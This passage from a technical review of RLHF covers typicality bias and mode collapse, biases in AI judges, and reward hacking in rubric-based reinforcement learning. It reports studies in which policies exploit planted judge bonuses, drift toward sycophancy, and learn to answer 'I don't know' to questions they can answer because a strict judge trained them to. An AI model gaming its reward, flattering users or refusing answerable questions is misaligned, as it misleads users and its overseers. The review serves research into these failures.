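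Multiplying the two scores instead of adding them is a simple way to get a similar effect. On a scale from 0 to 1, the stock refusal in the cleaning-products example gets 0 × 1 = 0, the careful answer gets 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, and the answer without warnings gets 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27. If someone asks how to build a bomb, full instructions get 0 because they are harmful, and a stock refusal gets 0 because it is useless. A refusal that gives a reason and offers some safe help scores higher than either. This still depends on the evaluator's judgement of harm, because a careful answer that gets 0 for harmlessness scores no better than "I can't answer that".

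## Answers that grow alike

A stock refusal fits almost any request that sounds dangerous, and answers to harmless requests can become interchangeable too. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) shows three short stories that a model wrote from the opening "Without a goodbye". In all three, a woman called Elara has vanished and her side of the bed is cold. A reader who saw only one of the stories would have no reason to complain.

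In mode collapse, a model keeps giving a few of its most likely answers and neglects others that would be just as good. Zhang and colleagues attribute this partly to labellers. Psychologists have found that people tend to like what they have seen before and to judge easy-to-read text as truer and better. If labellers do the same, they will prefer the more typical of two equally good answers. Zhang and colleagues call this preference typicality bias.

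### How a taste for the familiar narrows the output

They measure how typical an answer is by the probability that the reference model gives it, and assume that the learned reward is

usefulness + α × log(reference model's probability),

where α is the weight that labellers put on typicality. With this reward, the optimal-policy formula from earlier makes each answer's probability proportional to

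(reference model's probability)^(1 + α/β) × exp(usefulness / β).

Suppose the reference model gives three equally useful answers 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. Without the bias, the optimal policy keeps those shares. If α equals β, the exponent is 2. Squaring the shares gives 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, and dividing each by their sum gives about 66%, 24% and 11%. If α is five times β, the exponent is 6 and the shares are about 95%, 4% and 0.4%.

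A specific answer therefore has to be better than a general one to earn the same reward. If it is ten times less likely under the reference model, it loses α × ln 10, or about 2.3α. Specific details are usually harder to predict, so "check your recipe" is more likely than a mention of fresh yeast dissolved in warm water. But a typical answer isn't always generic, and the most typical answer to "What is the capital of France?" is also the most useful one.

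### How strong is the taste?

To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated each answer separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers with equal correctness ratings and calculated how predictable each answer was to a base model (a language model before any fine-tuning). They then fitted the Bradley-Terry model to the helpfulness ratings and got an α of 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, both with standard errors of about 0.07. An answer that was one standard deviation more predictable had 1.42 to 1.47 times the odds of getting the higher helpfulness rating.

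These values of α can't be used directly in the formula, because they were estimated with the average log-probability per token, and the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. For answers of 100 tokens, 0.57 becomes 0.0057, so with β at 0.1 the exponent is about 1.06, not 6.7. Even an exponent of 1.06 can matter, because the probabilities of whole answers differ enormously. Odds of 1.42 correspond to 0.35 points of reward, and with β at 0.1 the bias multiplies the more typical answer's odds by 1.42 to the tenth power, or about 33.

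Two equally correct answers can also differ in usefulness. The more predictable one may be clearer or better organised, in which case the raters were right to prefer it. In four other preference datasets, the chosen answer was the more typical one 4 to 12 percentage points more often than chance. But those comparisons didn't control for correctness, and GPT-4 labelled one of the datasets.

### How alike are the answers?

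*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) compared a summariser after supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to imitate example answers, with one that had also gone through reinforcement learning. Each wrote 16 summaries for each of 500 Reddit posts. After reinforcement learning, summaries of the same post varied much less in wording and meaning, though a test for logical contradictions between them showed no real difference.

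Summaries of different posts also became more alike on some measures, but only slightly. This smaller effect is closer to what makes an answer generic, since the text depends less on the question. Initial experiments with models that follow general instructions showed no meaningful difference, perhaps because the measures suit short texts.

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, compared models from many developers. They collected 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests and scored how similar the answers were in meaning, with 1 as the maximum. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Between different models, average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When asked for a motto for a self-help page, two Qwen models both wrote "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

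Comparing 0.8 with the 0.1 to 0.2 scored by randomly paired answers makes it look more extreme than it is. Answers to the same request share a subject and a format, so they will score fairly high even when their ideas differ. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) tested this with pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs scored above 0.8. The original study's same-request pairs did so two to three times as often, so a shared subject and format don't explain all of the similarity. Neither team collected answers from people, so it isn't clear how much of the rest is peculiar to language models.

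The best-known example in *Artificial Hivemind* is a request for a metaphor about time, where the answers seemed to form two groups, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". In answers that the paper's team shared from 43 models, the river's share was 90.2% and the weaver's 3.3%. When Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the request with 15 newer models, 80.5% of 750 answers mentioned a river and 13.6% a weaver, though some answers offered several metaphors. Other metaphors included a pickpocket, a glacier and a calligrapher. The answers therefore did cluster around the river, but there was little evidence of a second group around the weaver. Time was also one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried.

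One company's labellers wouldn't explain why other companies' models also use the river. The similarity suggests a shared cause, which could be a taste that most labellers have. Jiang and colleagues mention two other possibilities, shared data and training on text that other models wrote, but they didn't test any of the three.

They also had 25 people rate each of 750 answers, and compared the average ratings with the scores of six leading reward models. The two agreed less when the comparison covered only answers of similar quality. Some of that drop occurs simply because the answers vary less in quality. If a score is quality plus an equally variable error, it correlates with quality at 0.71. Halving the spread of quality lowers the correlation to 0.45, although the reward model is no worse than before. The drop still matters for training, because the ranking of answers that people like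 about equally depends largely on the reward model's errors, and the policy learns to favour whichever answer scores highest.

### Asking for several answers at once

Zhang and colleagues' remedy, verbalized sampling, needs no retraining. Instead of asking for a joke about coffee, the user asks for five jokes and the probability of each. A collapsed model gives its most typical response to any request, but the most typical response to a request for a range of jokes is itself a range. In creative writing, this made answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as direct requests did. People also rated how different pairs of outputs were, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

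| Task | One at a time | Five at once | Five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, nearly all the gain came from asking for five at once. Asking for probabilities helped more with poems and stories. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) reports that on simple questions with many valid answers, verbalized sampling did about as well as or worse than a plain request for all the answers. When GPT-4o could give up to 100 answers, asking for probabilities in the user's request lowered its coverage from 92.8% to 87.2%, while asking for them in the system prompt raised it from 76.3% to 77.6%.

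Zhang and colleagues also followed one model, Tulu 3, through its training. The base model's poems scored 45.4% for diversity, out of a possible 100%. With direct requests, the score fell to 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8% after DPO, less than a quarter of the base model's score. With verbalized sampling, the model after DPO kept 66.8% of the base model's diversity.

The model therefore still had much of its variety, and a different request could bring it out. This doesn't explain why ordinary requests no longer did. About 70% of the variety lost with direct requests disappeared during supervised fine-tuning, before training on any preference pairs, so a bias in those pairs can't have caused that part of the loss.

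### Other reasons for sameness

A model that imitates a narrow set of examples will give narrow answers. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) traced this in Olmo 3, an open family of models whose developers published a copy from each stage of training. The Think version learned from about 2.3 million examples of reasoning written by two other models. The Instruct version started from the fine-tuned Think model, then learned from a wider range of sources. RL-Zero went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. The table shows the change in diversity of meaning at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's diversity, averaged over 15 tasks.

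| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

Training on preference pairs seems to have reduced variety only slightly in the Think version, perhaps because there was little left to remove. It reduced variety more in the Instruct version, but some of those pairs came from a GPT model's judgements, so the drop doesn't reflect human preferences alone. Labellers' preferences may also have reached Olmo indirectly through the Think examples, since the two models that wrote them had been through training of their own.

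*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) finds that supervised fine-tuning can leave a model's answers either too similar or too varied compared with the target data, depending on the model and the dataset.

Karouzos and colleagues found that switching off a finished model's reasoning left the diversity of its answers as low as before. They conclude that changing how people use a model can't fix the problem by itself, but this was the only such change they tested. Schaeffer and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues found that different prompts increased diversity.

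The training objective can also narrow the output without any preference for typical text. As the earlier example of praise showed, a weak KL penalty lets a small difference in score become a large difference in frequency, even if the difference in score is just noise in the reward model. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the narrowing to the goal of maximising average reward, and argues that the KL penalty only counteracts it. *Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training* (2026) cites a finding by Slocum and colleagues that preference learning with a KL penalty can amplify dominant preferences. The two claims are compatible, since a weak penalty may not counteract the narrowing enough.

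When Kirk and colleagues strengthened the penalty, the summaries of each post became less varied as well as worse. Under the formula, a stronger penalty should preserve variety, so real training must depart from the formula somewhere.

On questions with a right answer, a loss of variety is often intended. The base Olmo model got 56% of a set of school maths problems right, and the Think version got 93%. Wrong answers differ from each other and from the right one, so removing them makes the output less diverse. To allow for this, Karouzos and colleagues also measured diversity among correct answers alone. Less than 10% of the original loss of diversity remained on one coding test, compared with 57% to 64% for maths and 83% for instructions with checkable requirements, such as a set format.

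Answers can also agree on a mistake. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, the majority answer out of 16 was less accurate than a single answer, because the models' answers had converged on the misconception.

Stories have no single right answer. Diversity of meaning fell from 0.54 in the base model's stories to about 0.20 in the finished Olmo models' stories, but an AI judge preferred the finished models' stories more than 97% of the time. Over the same training, the Think version's stories became more varied in wording even as they grew more alike in meaning, with the wording score rising from 0.23 to 0.80.

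### Which experiments isolate labellers' taste?

The HelpSteer analysis comes closest to isolating a preference for typical text, but it only examined ratings and didn't train a policy. Kirk and colleagues optimised against the same reward model in different ways. With best-of-16 sampling, summaries of different posts were about as varied as without it, or more varied, on measures of wording and meaning. The reward model's preferences alone therefore weren't enough to make those summaries alike. But best-of-16 is mild optimisation, with a KL divergence of about 1.8 at most, and the same preferences might have had more effect under heavier optimisation.

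RL-Zero shows that reinforcement learning can preserve most of a model's variety when no supervised fine-tuning or DPO comes first. But it also improved the model much less. Its variants solved only 50% to 61% of the maths problems, so they may have kept their variety partly because they changed so little.

A more direct test would train two reward models on the same pairs, weighting the pairs for the second model so that typical answers have no advantage over equally good unusual ones. Researchers would then train the same policy against each, with the same β. If typicality bias matters, the second policy should keep more variety, and the answers missing from the first should mostly be ones to which the reference model gave low probability. If the objective causes the narrowing instead, both policies should narrow about equally, sometimes toward unusual answers that happened to score well.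 Zhang and colleagues leave correcting the reward model to future work.

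## When the evaluator is a language model

A GPT model, rather than a person, chose the preferred answer in some of the preference pairs used to train Olmo. An AI judge costs much less than a human labeller and can grade new answers during training. A policy trained this way can overfit to the judge's preferences and to the wording of the judge's instructions.

### How AI judges enter training

A language model can label preference pairs, as in Constitutional AI, and a reward model then learns from the labels as if people had supplied them. *FairJudge* (2026) names UltraFeedback as a large public dataset of AI feedback that developers can use this way.

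A judge can also score each new answer directly. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) had judges score answers from 0 to 9. The reward was the average of the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gave each one. If a judge gives a 7 a probability of 60% and an 8 a probability of 40%, the reward is 7.4. Even a slight preference for some style therefore changes the reward.

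The third option is a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria for one particular prompt. The judge described in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) has to answer true or false for every criterion and give no explanation. Criteria with negative weights describe faults. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, combine the verdicts like this:

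reward = (weights of wanted features present + weights of faults avoided) / sum of all weights,

ignoring minus signs. Suppose the rubric for the question about bread dough gives 3 points for suggesting a warmer place, 2 for explaining how to tell that the yeast is dead, 2 for explaining how to add fresh yeast, and −3 for a false claim. The useful reply near the start of this report scores 10/10. The padded reply scores 6/10, because it mentions a warmer spot and says nothing false. The evasive reply still gets 3/10 for avoiding the fault. Adding four paragraphs of filler to the useful reply would leave its score at 10/10, since no criterion mentions length.

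### What AI judges like

Bharadwaj and colleagues gave their counterfactual pairs to Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On average, these models chose the more sycophantic version about 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about 50% of the time. A reward model that learned from choices split 80 to 20 would score the more sycophantic version about 1.39 points higher, while one that learned from an even split would score both versions the same. Replacing the human judges with these models could therefore teach a reward model to strongly favor sycophancy when the human labels would not.

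Individual people often disagreed about sycophancy, and only about 22% of their verdicts were unanimous, so the human figure doesn't mean that they were indifferent to every pair. The judges' prompt called for the "better" response without defining the word, and for a verdict before any justification, so different instructions might have produced different choices. GPT-4o had written both versions in each pair, so a bias toward its own writing wouldn't obviously favour the flattering one. The judges' choices differed most from people's on length and vagueness.

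Many judges favour their own writing, a tendency called self-preference. It is difficult to measure because a strong model's answers may really be better. *UDA* (2025) compares judges' ratings of their own answers with other judges' ratings of the same answers. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark for chat models, the difference ranged from −38% to +90%, so some judges rated their own answers lower than other judges did. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) tested judges that take images as well as text and found self-preference in all of them. It was relatively strong in Gemini 2.5 Pro and relatively weak in GPT-4o. Qwen models also favoured other Qwen models in nine of 12 pairings.

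A judge with this bias rewards a policy for sounding like the judge, whatever the question. If many developers rely on the same few judges, that could be another reason different companies' models give similar answers, though neither study tests this.

Judges can also give too much weight to presentation. *Style Wins, Substance Loses* (2026) finds that judges rate the same scientific ideas differently when they are presented in different styles. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) cites research in which judges missed changes that should have mattered, and other research in which they accepted claims that a cited passage didn't support.

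Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, measured how often judges accept wrong answers to school maths problems when they haven't seen the correct ones. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model accepted 65% of the wrong answers it had written. Llama 3.1 accepted 48% of them and Gemma 3 accepted 76%. Zhou argues that without the correct answer, a judge can only assess whether an answer looks right.

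### How a judge's tastes reach the policy

To isolate the judge's influence, *QUBRIC* (2026) changed the judge and kept everything else the same. A Claude Sonnet judge rewarded longer answers than the other judges did, and more of the answers from the policy trained with it reached the length limit.

In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) deliberately biased an AI judge's rubric score by adding half a point whenever an answer had a chosen feature: certain words, a blessing, self-praise, or a set format. They tried each feature on two tasks, and the policy, a small Qwen3 model, learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight runs. Its total reward then kept rising while the original rubric score levelled off or fell.

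Without a planted preference, training on health questions raised the model's score on a medical benchmark from 42.8 to 47.4. With a bonus for self-praise, the score fell to 36.1, lower than before training. The model found some bonuses within 70 training steps but took more than 450 to find others. It tended to find a bonus sooner when the rewarded feature already appeared in good answers. It never exploited two of the bonuses, and the researchers suspect this is because it rarely produced those features by chance.

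A benchmark with an AI judge can miss this damage. After training on the other task, instruction following, the self-praising model scored 23.7 on a strict instruction-following test, while the model trained without a planted preference scored 33.3. On Arena-Hard, where an AI judge compares answers, the self-praising model scored higher, 10.5 to 8.5.

*Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) provides the most detailed measurement with real judges. In 814 training runs, models with 7 or 8 billion parameters learned to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". An answer scored 1 if the judge accepted it and 0 if not, and "I don't know" always scored 0.5. A lenient judge accepted so many wrong answers that the models learned to answer every question, so Yue and Vance made the judges stricter.

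One strict Qwen judge doubted answers about the capitals of former states, such as the Roman Empire. After training with this judge, Llama replied "I don't know" to 98% of the new questions about such capitals that it had answered correctly before training. It still answered questions about present-day capitals. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", Llama gave the right capital for 94% of the questions it had refused to answer.

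Llama correctly answered only 12 questions about former capitals in the training set of 750, and the judge rejected 11 of those answers. To confirm that these verdicts caused the refusals, Yue and Vance took the verdicts the judge gave at a more lenient setting and changed only those 12. Llama refused 5% of the new questions about former capitals when all 12 verdicts were favourable and 90% when all were unfavourable.

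The Llama policy also refused many of the former capitals that its own judge would have accepted, from 62% to 95% of them depending on which of four strict judges trained it. Standard measurements didn't reveal the problem because the judges changed which questions the policy refused but barely changed how many. Per 100 new questions, policies trained with strict judges refused 25.5 answers they knew, compared with 26.6 for policies trained with random rejections at the same rate.

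A judge's mistake about one particular answer mostly affected only that question. A judge's preference carried over to other questions when the policy could recognise where it applied, either from the type of question or from the form of its own answer. Length is easy to recognise, and judges that rewarded long answers made answers to new questions longer in all eight runs. With an OLMo judge, Llama's answers to one set of questions doubled in length, and it correctly answered a third of the questions it had previously got wrong. The extra words were therefore not all padding, although a longer answer also has more chances to include the accepted phrase. Yue and Vance tested only short factual answers, so these patterns may not hold for advice or essays.

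*Judging the Judges* (2026) warns that combining several judges reduces their individual biases but not the ones they share. In Yue and Vance's experiment, a majority vote of five judges still rejected 10 or 11 of the 12 crucial answers, and the two policies refused to name 85% and 95% of the former capitals they knew. Zhou required three judges from different model families to agree before accepting an answer, but the three still accepted 55% of a trained policy's wrong answers.

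### Do the tastes build up over generations?

If developers use one generation of models to grade the next, a judge's preferences could grow stronger each time. For this to happen, the policy would have to learn to write the kind of answers the judge prefers, and then prefer such answers when it became the judge. The experiments above support the first step, and self-preference makes the second plausible. No published experiment seems to follow a chain of models in which each one grades its successor.

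The closest evidence comes from models trained on their own judgments. Zhou had a Qwen3 model write answers to maths problems, judge them, and train with DPO to prefer the ones it had accepted. Over two rounds, the share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while its accuracy stayed at about 20%. The wrong answers it accepted were shorter after training, so longer answers don't explain the higher acceptance rate.

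Further rounds made little difference because the judge already accepted nearly every answer. The gap between acceptance and accuracy can't exceed the share of answers that are wrong. Zhou had kept accuracy low by suppressing the model's reasoning, so the gap could reach about 79 percentage points, and training brought it to 73.5. When the model could reason, it got most answers right and the gap was only about 9 to 13 points. The gap therefore can't grow large when a capable model answers easy questions, but many open-ended requests have no reliable measure of accuracy, so we can't tell how large it could get.

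In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave a model a trait, such as superstitious optimism, then repeatedly trained new models on their predecessors' answers. With ordinary fine-tuning, the trait usually persisted or faded. Under DPO, it grew reliably when the latest model's answers were always labelled better than the original model's and each round continued training the model from the previous round. Restarting from the original model each time mostly prevented the growth. No judge chose between the answers, so the experiment shows what would happen if evaluators consistently preferred the newest model's answers, but it doesn't test whether they would.

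*Alignment Tampering* (2026) reports that when GPT-4.1 ranked answers over repeated rounds, a bias grew quickly at first, and later rounds suppressed it with some loss of quality. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, cites evidence that self-preference grows when a model trains on its own ratings. Whether an evaluator's preferences compound probably depends on whether new training data still contains good answers without the favoured feature and whether the model is rewarded for giving them.

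### Rubrics, and answers written to satisfy them

Grading against a rubric should leave less room for a judge's taste, because the judge has to look for specific content. Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI tested this by training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and science questions, with a training judge grading its answers against rubrics. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the same answers against the same rubrics. At regular intervals, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as satisfied and calculated the share that all three panel members rejected.

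| Training judge | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39% → 65% | 63% → 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21% throughout | 19–28% throughout |

Under the weaker judge, most of the policy's apparent progress was eventually false. Its score on a separate medical benchmark peaked at step 200 and then fell by a quarter of what it had gained. The stronger judge made far fewer mistakes, and its error rate didn't rise during training.

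Both judges failed in the same ways. They gave full credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, when it implied a required point without stating it, or when it covered the right topic but didn't make the required claim. Each of these accounted for roughly a third of the errors. Because of these errors, an answer can score well by touching on every item in a rubric without explaining any of them properly.

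A better judge can't enforce a criterion that isn't in the rubric. Even with the stronger training judge, AI judges that had the rubric preferred the trained policy's answers, while AI judges without it preferred the original model's. The trained policy's answers had become more complete and included more of the required items, but they were less accurate, concise and relevant. The judges without a rubric have biases too, but AI judges tend to favor long, comprehensive answers, so a preference for length wouldn't explain why they chose the original model.

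Every criterion in these datasets had a positive weight, so answers lost no points for irrelevant or false additions. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) recommends including negative criteria for common errors and giving factual correctness more weight than style. This should discourage the faults that a rubric's author anticipates, but a policy may learn others.

### Reference answers and automatic checks

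Showing the judge a correct answer removed the particular doubt that Yue and Vance had found. Policies trained with this judge didn't refuse any questions about former capitals they knew. But on one set of questions, one of two Qwen runs still produced a policy that answered "I don't know" to everything. The study of judges that take images found self-preference both with and without a reference answer, so providing one doesn't guarantee an impartial judge. For open-ended requests, a reference is also only one of many possible good answers.

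An automatic check can replace the judge as the source of reward. When Zhou rewarded answers for exactly matching the correct result, accuracy rose by about 3 percentage points, and the gap between the judge's verdicts and the truth barely changed. Training on those verdicts had raised the judge's acceptance rate without improving accuracy.

But an automatic check can reject good answers. On the NQ-open question set, Yue and Vance's answer key rejected 37% to 39% of correct answers because they didn't match its wording. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of being right and the key accepts 62% of right answers. Answering then earns 0.43 on average, less than the 0.5 for "I don't know". Llama learned to respond "I don't know" to 70% of new questions, and Qwen responded that way to all of them in four of six runs.

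Yue and Vance had more success with a reward based on agreement among the model's own answers, which required no judge or answer key. Before training, they sampled 32 answers to each question from the model. If at least 20 agreed, that answer earned the reward, and otherwise only "I don't know" did. The resulting policies did about as well as those trained with the answer key, and refused only 9% to 11% of the former-capital questions they could answer correctly. The method worked less well when the model was overconfident, because it then rewarded wrong answers that most of the samples shared.

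### Judges that reason before scoring

A judge can also write out its reasoning before giving a score. Liu and colleagues compared judges that did this with judges that didn't, using the larger model gpt-oss-120b as the standard of quality. They trained Qwen3 judges to imitate its scores, trained policies against those judges, and then had gpt-oss-120b grade the policies' responses.

Judges that didn't reason failed at every size. The policies eventually earned close to the maximum reward from their own judges while gpt-oss-120b rated them lower and lower. Larger judges only delayed this. The delay partly fits *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026), which finds that within a model family, policies fool the larger judge less deeply. Giving the largest judge rubrics written by gpt-oss-120b raised its agreement with that model from 87.8 to 89.7, where 100 is perfect, but didn't prevent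 the failure.

Policies trained against reasoning judges kept improving, as scored by gpt-oss-120b. One of these judges had only 4 billion parameters, and its agreement score of 85.9 was lower than that of the largest judge without reasoning. A developer who chose a judge by agreement alone would have picked the wrong one by this test. But AI judges have accepted answers with no useful content, and training has converged on such answers, including in this experiment. The high scores therefore don't show that reasoning judges made the policies more useful.

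The order in which a judge reasons can matter more than whether it reasons. When Zhou told a judge to recompute the solution to a maths problem while looking at a proposed answer, the judge still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers. When the judge had to commit to its own answer first, it would accept a wrong answer only if it had made the same mistake, and the rate fell to 1.2%.

A language model judge can check a sum by comparing the reply with its own answer, because two correct answers match. But two good replies about bread dough might recommend different things, and a judge that accepted only replies like its own would reject one of them. Using that judge's verdicts as a reward would train the policy to copy the judge.

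## Correcting the reward model, and testing whether the correction worked

A developer who finds that a reward model overrates long or vague answers can change the preference pairs it learns from, redesign the model, or adjust its scores afterwards. Any of these changes can improve the reward model's test results. Showing that they lead to better answers is harder, because once one shortcut stops earning reward, training can push the language model toward another.

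### Changing the training pairs

Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained their reward models on counterfactual pairs for the five features they had tested. They took Skywork pairs in which neither answer had the feature and had GPT-4o rewrite the rejected answer to add it in exaggerated form. The chosen answer was unchanged and still labeled as preferred. For jargon, this gave pairs in which a plain answer was preferred to one full of technical terms. They also mixed in ordinary Chatbot Arena pairs to keep the new data from differing too much from normal answers.

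On average, the reward models' disagreement with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5% of pairs. The average gap between how often they and people chose the exaggerated version fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, barely changed. But the results differed by feature:

| Feature | Change in disagreement with people, in percentage points |
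|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 |
| Jargon | −17.1 |
| Length | −3.4 |
| Sycophancy | +3.8 |
| Structure | +4.7 |

The two increases come from how the researchers built the pairs. They always marked the exaggerated version as rejected, so the reward model learned to score lists lower whatever the question. The original reward models hadn't favoured lists or flattery more than people did, so lowering those scores was an overcorrection, as Bharadwaj and colleagues acknowledge. A developer could avoid this by having people judge each new pair and marking the exaggerated version as rejected only when they reject it.

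More disagreement with people about sycophancy isn't necessarily a failure, because the measure treats the majority's choice as correct, and a developer may want a reward model that scores flattery lower than people do.

GPT-4o wrote both the training rewrites and the test pairs, so some of the improvement may apply only to the kind of vague writing GPT-4o produces. The researchers also didn't train a policy against the corrected reward models.

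*RRM* (2025) instead shuffles answers between prompts. The question about bread dough might appear with an answer about laptops, which loses to any answer about dough, even a shorter or messier one. If both answers are about laptops, they count as a tie. Suppose the longer answer wins 60% of the original pairs, and a developer adds an equal number of these ties. The longer answer now wins 55% overall, and the bonus for length falls from about 0.41 to 0.20. This assumes that the reward model applies the same length bonus to every answer. If it can distinguish on-topic answers from off-topic ones, it can keep the full bonus for those on topic.

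Lamparth and colleagues include RRM in a survey of 30 published corrections. When RRM's developers used the corrected reward model to label pairs for DPO, the policy's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 33.5% to 52.5%, and its answers became shorter. They tested one policy and reported no margin of error. The reward model's accuracy on the reasoning part of RewardBench fell from 94.6% to 90.6%.

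Singhal and colleagues balanced the preference pairs so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones. This helped on the Stack data, but on RLCD, AI judges preferred the resulting policy to the ordinary one only 44% of the time. When Bu and colleagues (2025) tried balancing on WebGPT, their policy's answers shrank from 198 tokens before reinforcement learning to 125 after it. GPT-4o judged the policy worse in 45% of comparisons and better in 25%.

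### Changing the reward model

*ODIN* (2024) gives the reward model two outputs. Training pushes one to correlate with answer length and the other not to, while their sum has to predict the labels. The developer then discards the length output and trains the policy on the other one. According to Lamparth and colleagues, the remaining score had almost no correlation with length on new pairs, and policies trained on it did better than ordinary ones at the same answer length.

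Two other teams had less success with ODIN. Bu and colleagues found no advantage over an ordinary reward model, though they compared policies after the same amount of training instead of at the same answer length. Kim and colleagues (2026) got a length-corrected win rate of 12% with ODIN and 19% with an ordinary reward model. But their ODIN policy also did worse than the model they started from, which scored 17%, so they may not have implemented the method correctly.

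Discarding the length output also assumes that length never matters. Bu and colleagues found that both balancing and the two-output design more than doubled the reward model's error rate on prompts where labellers preferred the longer answer. Their version keeps the length output and learns how much weight to give it for each prompt. GPT-4o preferred the resulting policy's answers in 37% of comparisons and the ordinary policy's in 28%. The resulting policy's answers were also shorter, at 228 tokens instead of 261.

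InfoRM, the method in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, uses an information bottleneck, which limits how much information about an answer can reach the final score and trains the model to keep whatever best predicts the label. This should remove quirks that appear in only a few pairs, but it is less suited to removing a bias the labels share, because that bias helps predict them. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed DIR, a later method based on the same idea, and concluded that its results don't separate removing bias from general improvement.

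An ensemble combines the scores of several reward models. Coste and colleagues reported in 2023 that ensembles reduce overoptimisation. One reason to expect this is that if five reward models make independent errors of typical size 1, the error in their average is typically about 0.45. But if all five add half a point for length, both their average and their lowest score will include that half point.

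Eisenstein and colleagues (2024) found that an AI judge rated answers chosen by an ensemble of reward models significantly better than answers chosen by a single reward model. But faults shared by the ensemble's models remained, including a preference for longer summaries. Reward models trained on the same labels, or built from the same language model, are likely to share many such faults.

### Penalties and early stopping

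Stopping training early limits every shortcut, including ones nobody has noticed, and the curves that Gao and colleagues measured suggest it often sacrifices little answer quality. But it doesn't remove shortcuts that appear early in training.

Subtracting points for an unwanted feature is more targeted. Lamparth and colleagues tested this by training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model against an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model. They used GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares each answer's reward with those of other answers to the same prompt. The reward was

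reward model's score − λ × number of tokens / 100,

with λ set to 0, 4 or 8. At the highest setting, an answer of 200 tokens lost 16 points. They ran each version four times with different random seeds.

They then tested the policies on TriviaQA, where a model answers trivia questions in its own words, and on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. On TriviaQA, the model also had to state how likely its answer was to be right. The last row of the table shows how often a model abandoned a correct answer when the user questioned it.

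| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Correct answers abandoned | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

The penalty shortened the answers, as intended, but accuracy on TriviaQA fell by 15 percentage points. A developer who checked only length and MMLU would have missed this and called the penalty a success. Stated confidence also became a worse guide to which answers were right. Its score fell from 0.72 to 0.65, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. None of this happened without the penalty, so reinforcement learning by itself wasn't the cause. Sycophancy didn't change significantly.

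Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution, in which removing the reward for one shortcut leads the policy to exploit another. They argue that a length penalty further rewards the policy for dropping hedges, because hedges add words and reward models already tend to score hedged answers lower.

The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence that the penalty did harm. The gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 0.24 to 0.43, but only 0.04 of that increase came from higher confidence. The rest came from more wrong answers, which dropping hedges doesn't obviously explain. The researchers didn't test whether the reward favoured confidence more strongly in the penalised policy's answers, or whether that policy refused more questions.

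The stronger penalty also more than cancelled the length added by training. Training without a penalty lengthened the average answer by only 12 tokens, while the stronger penalty left answers 22 tokens shorter than before training. The weaker penalty left them slightly shorter than before training, and the other changes at that setting were at or near the edge of statistical significance. The clear damage came with the stronger penalty, so a developer might avoid most of it by choosing a penalty that only prevents answers from getting longer.

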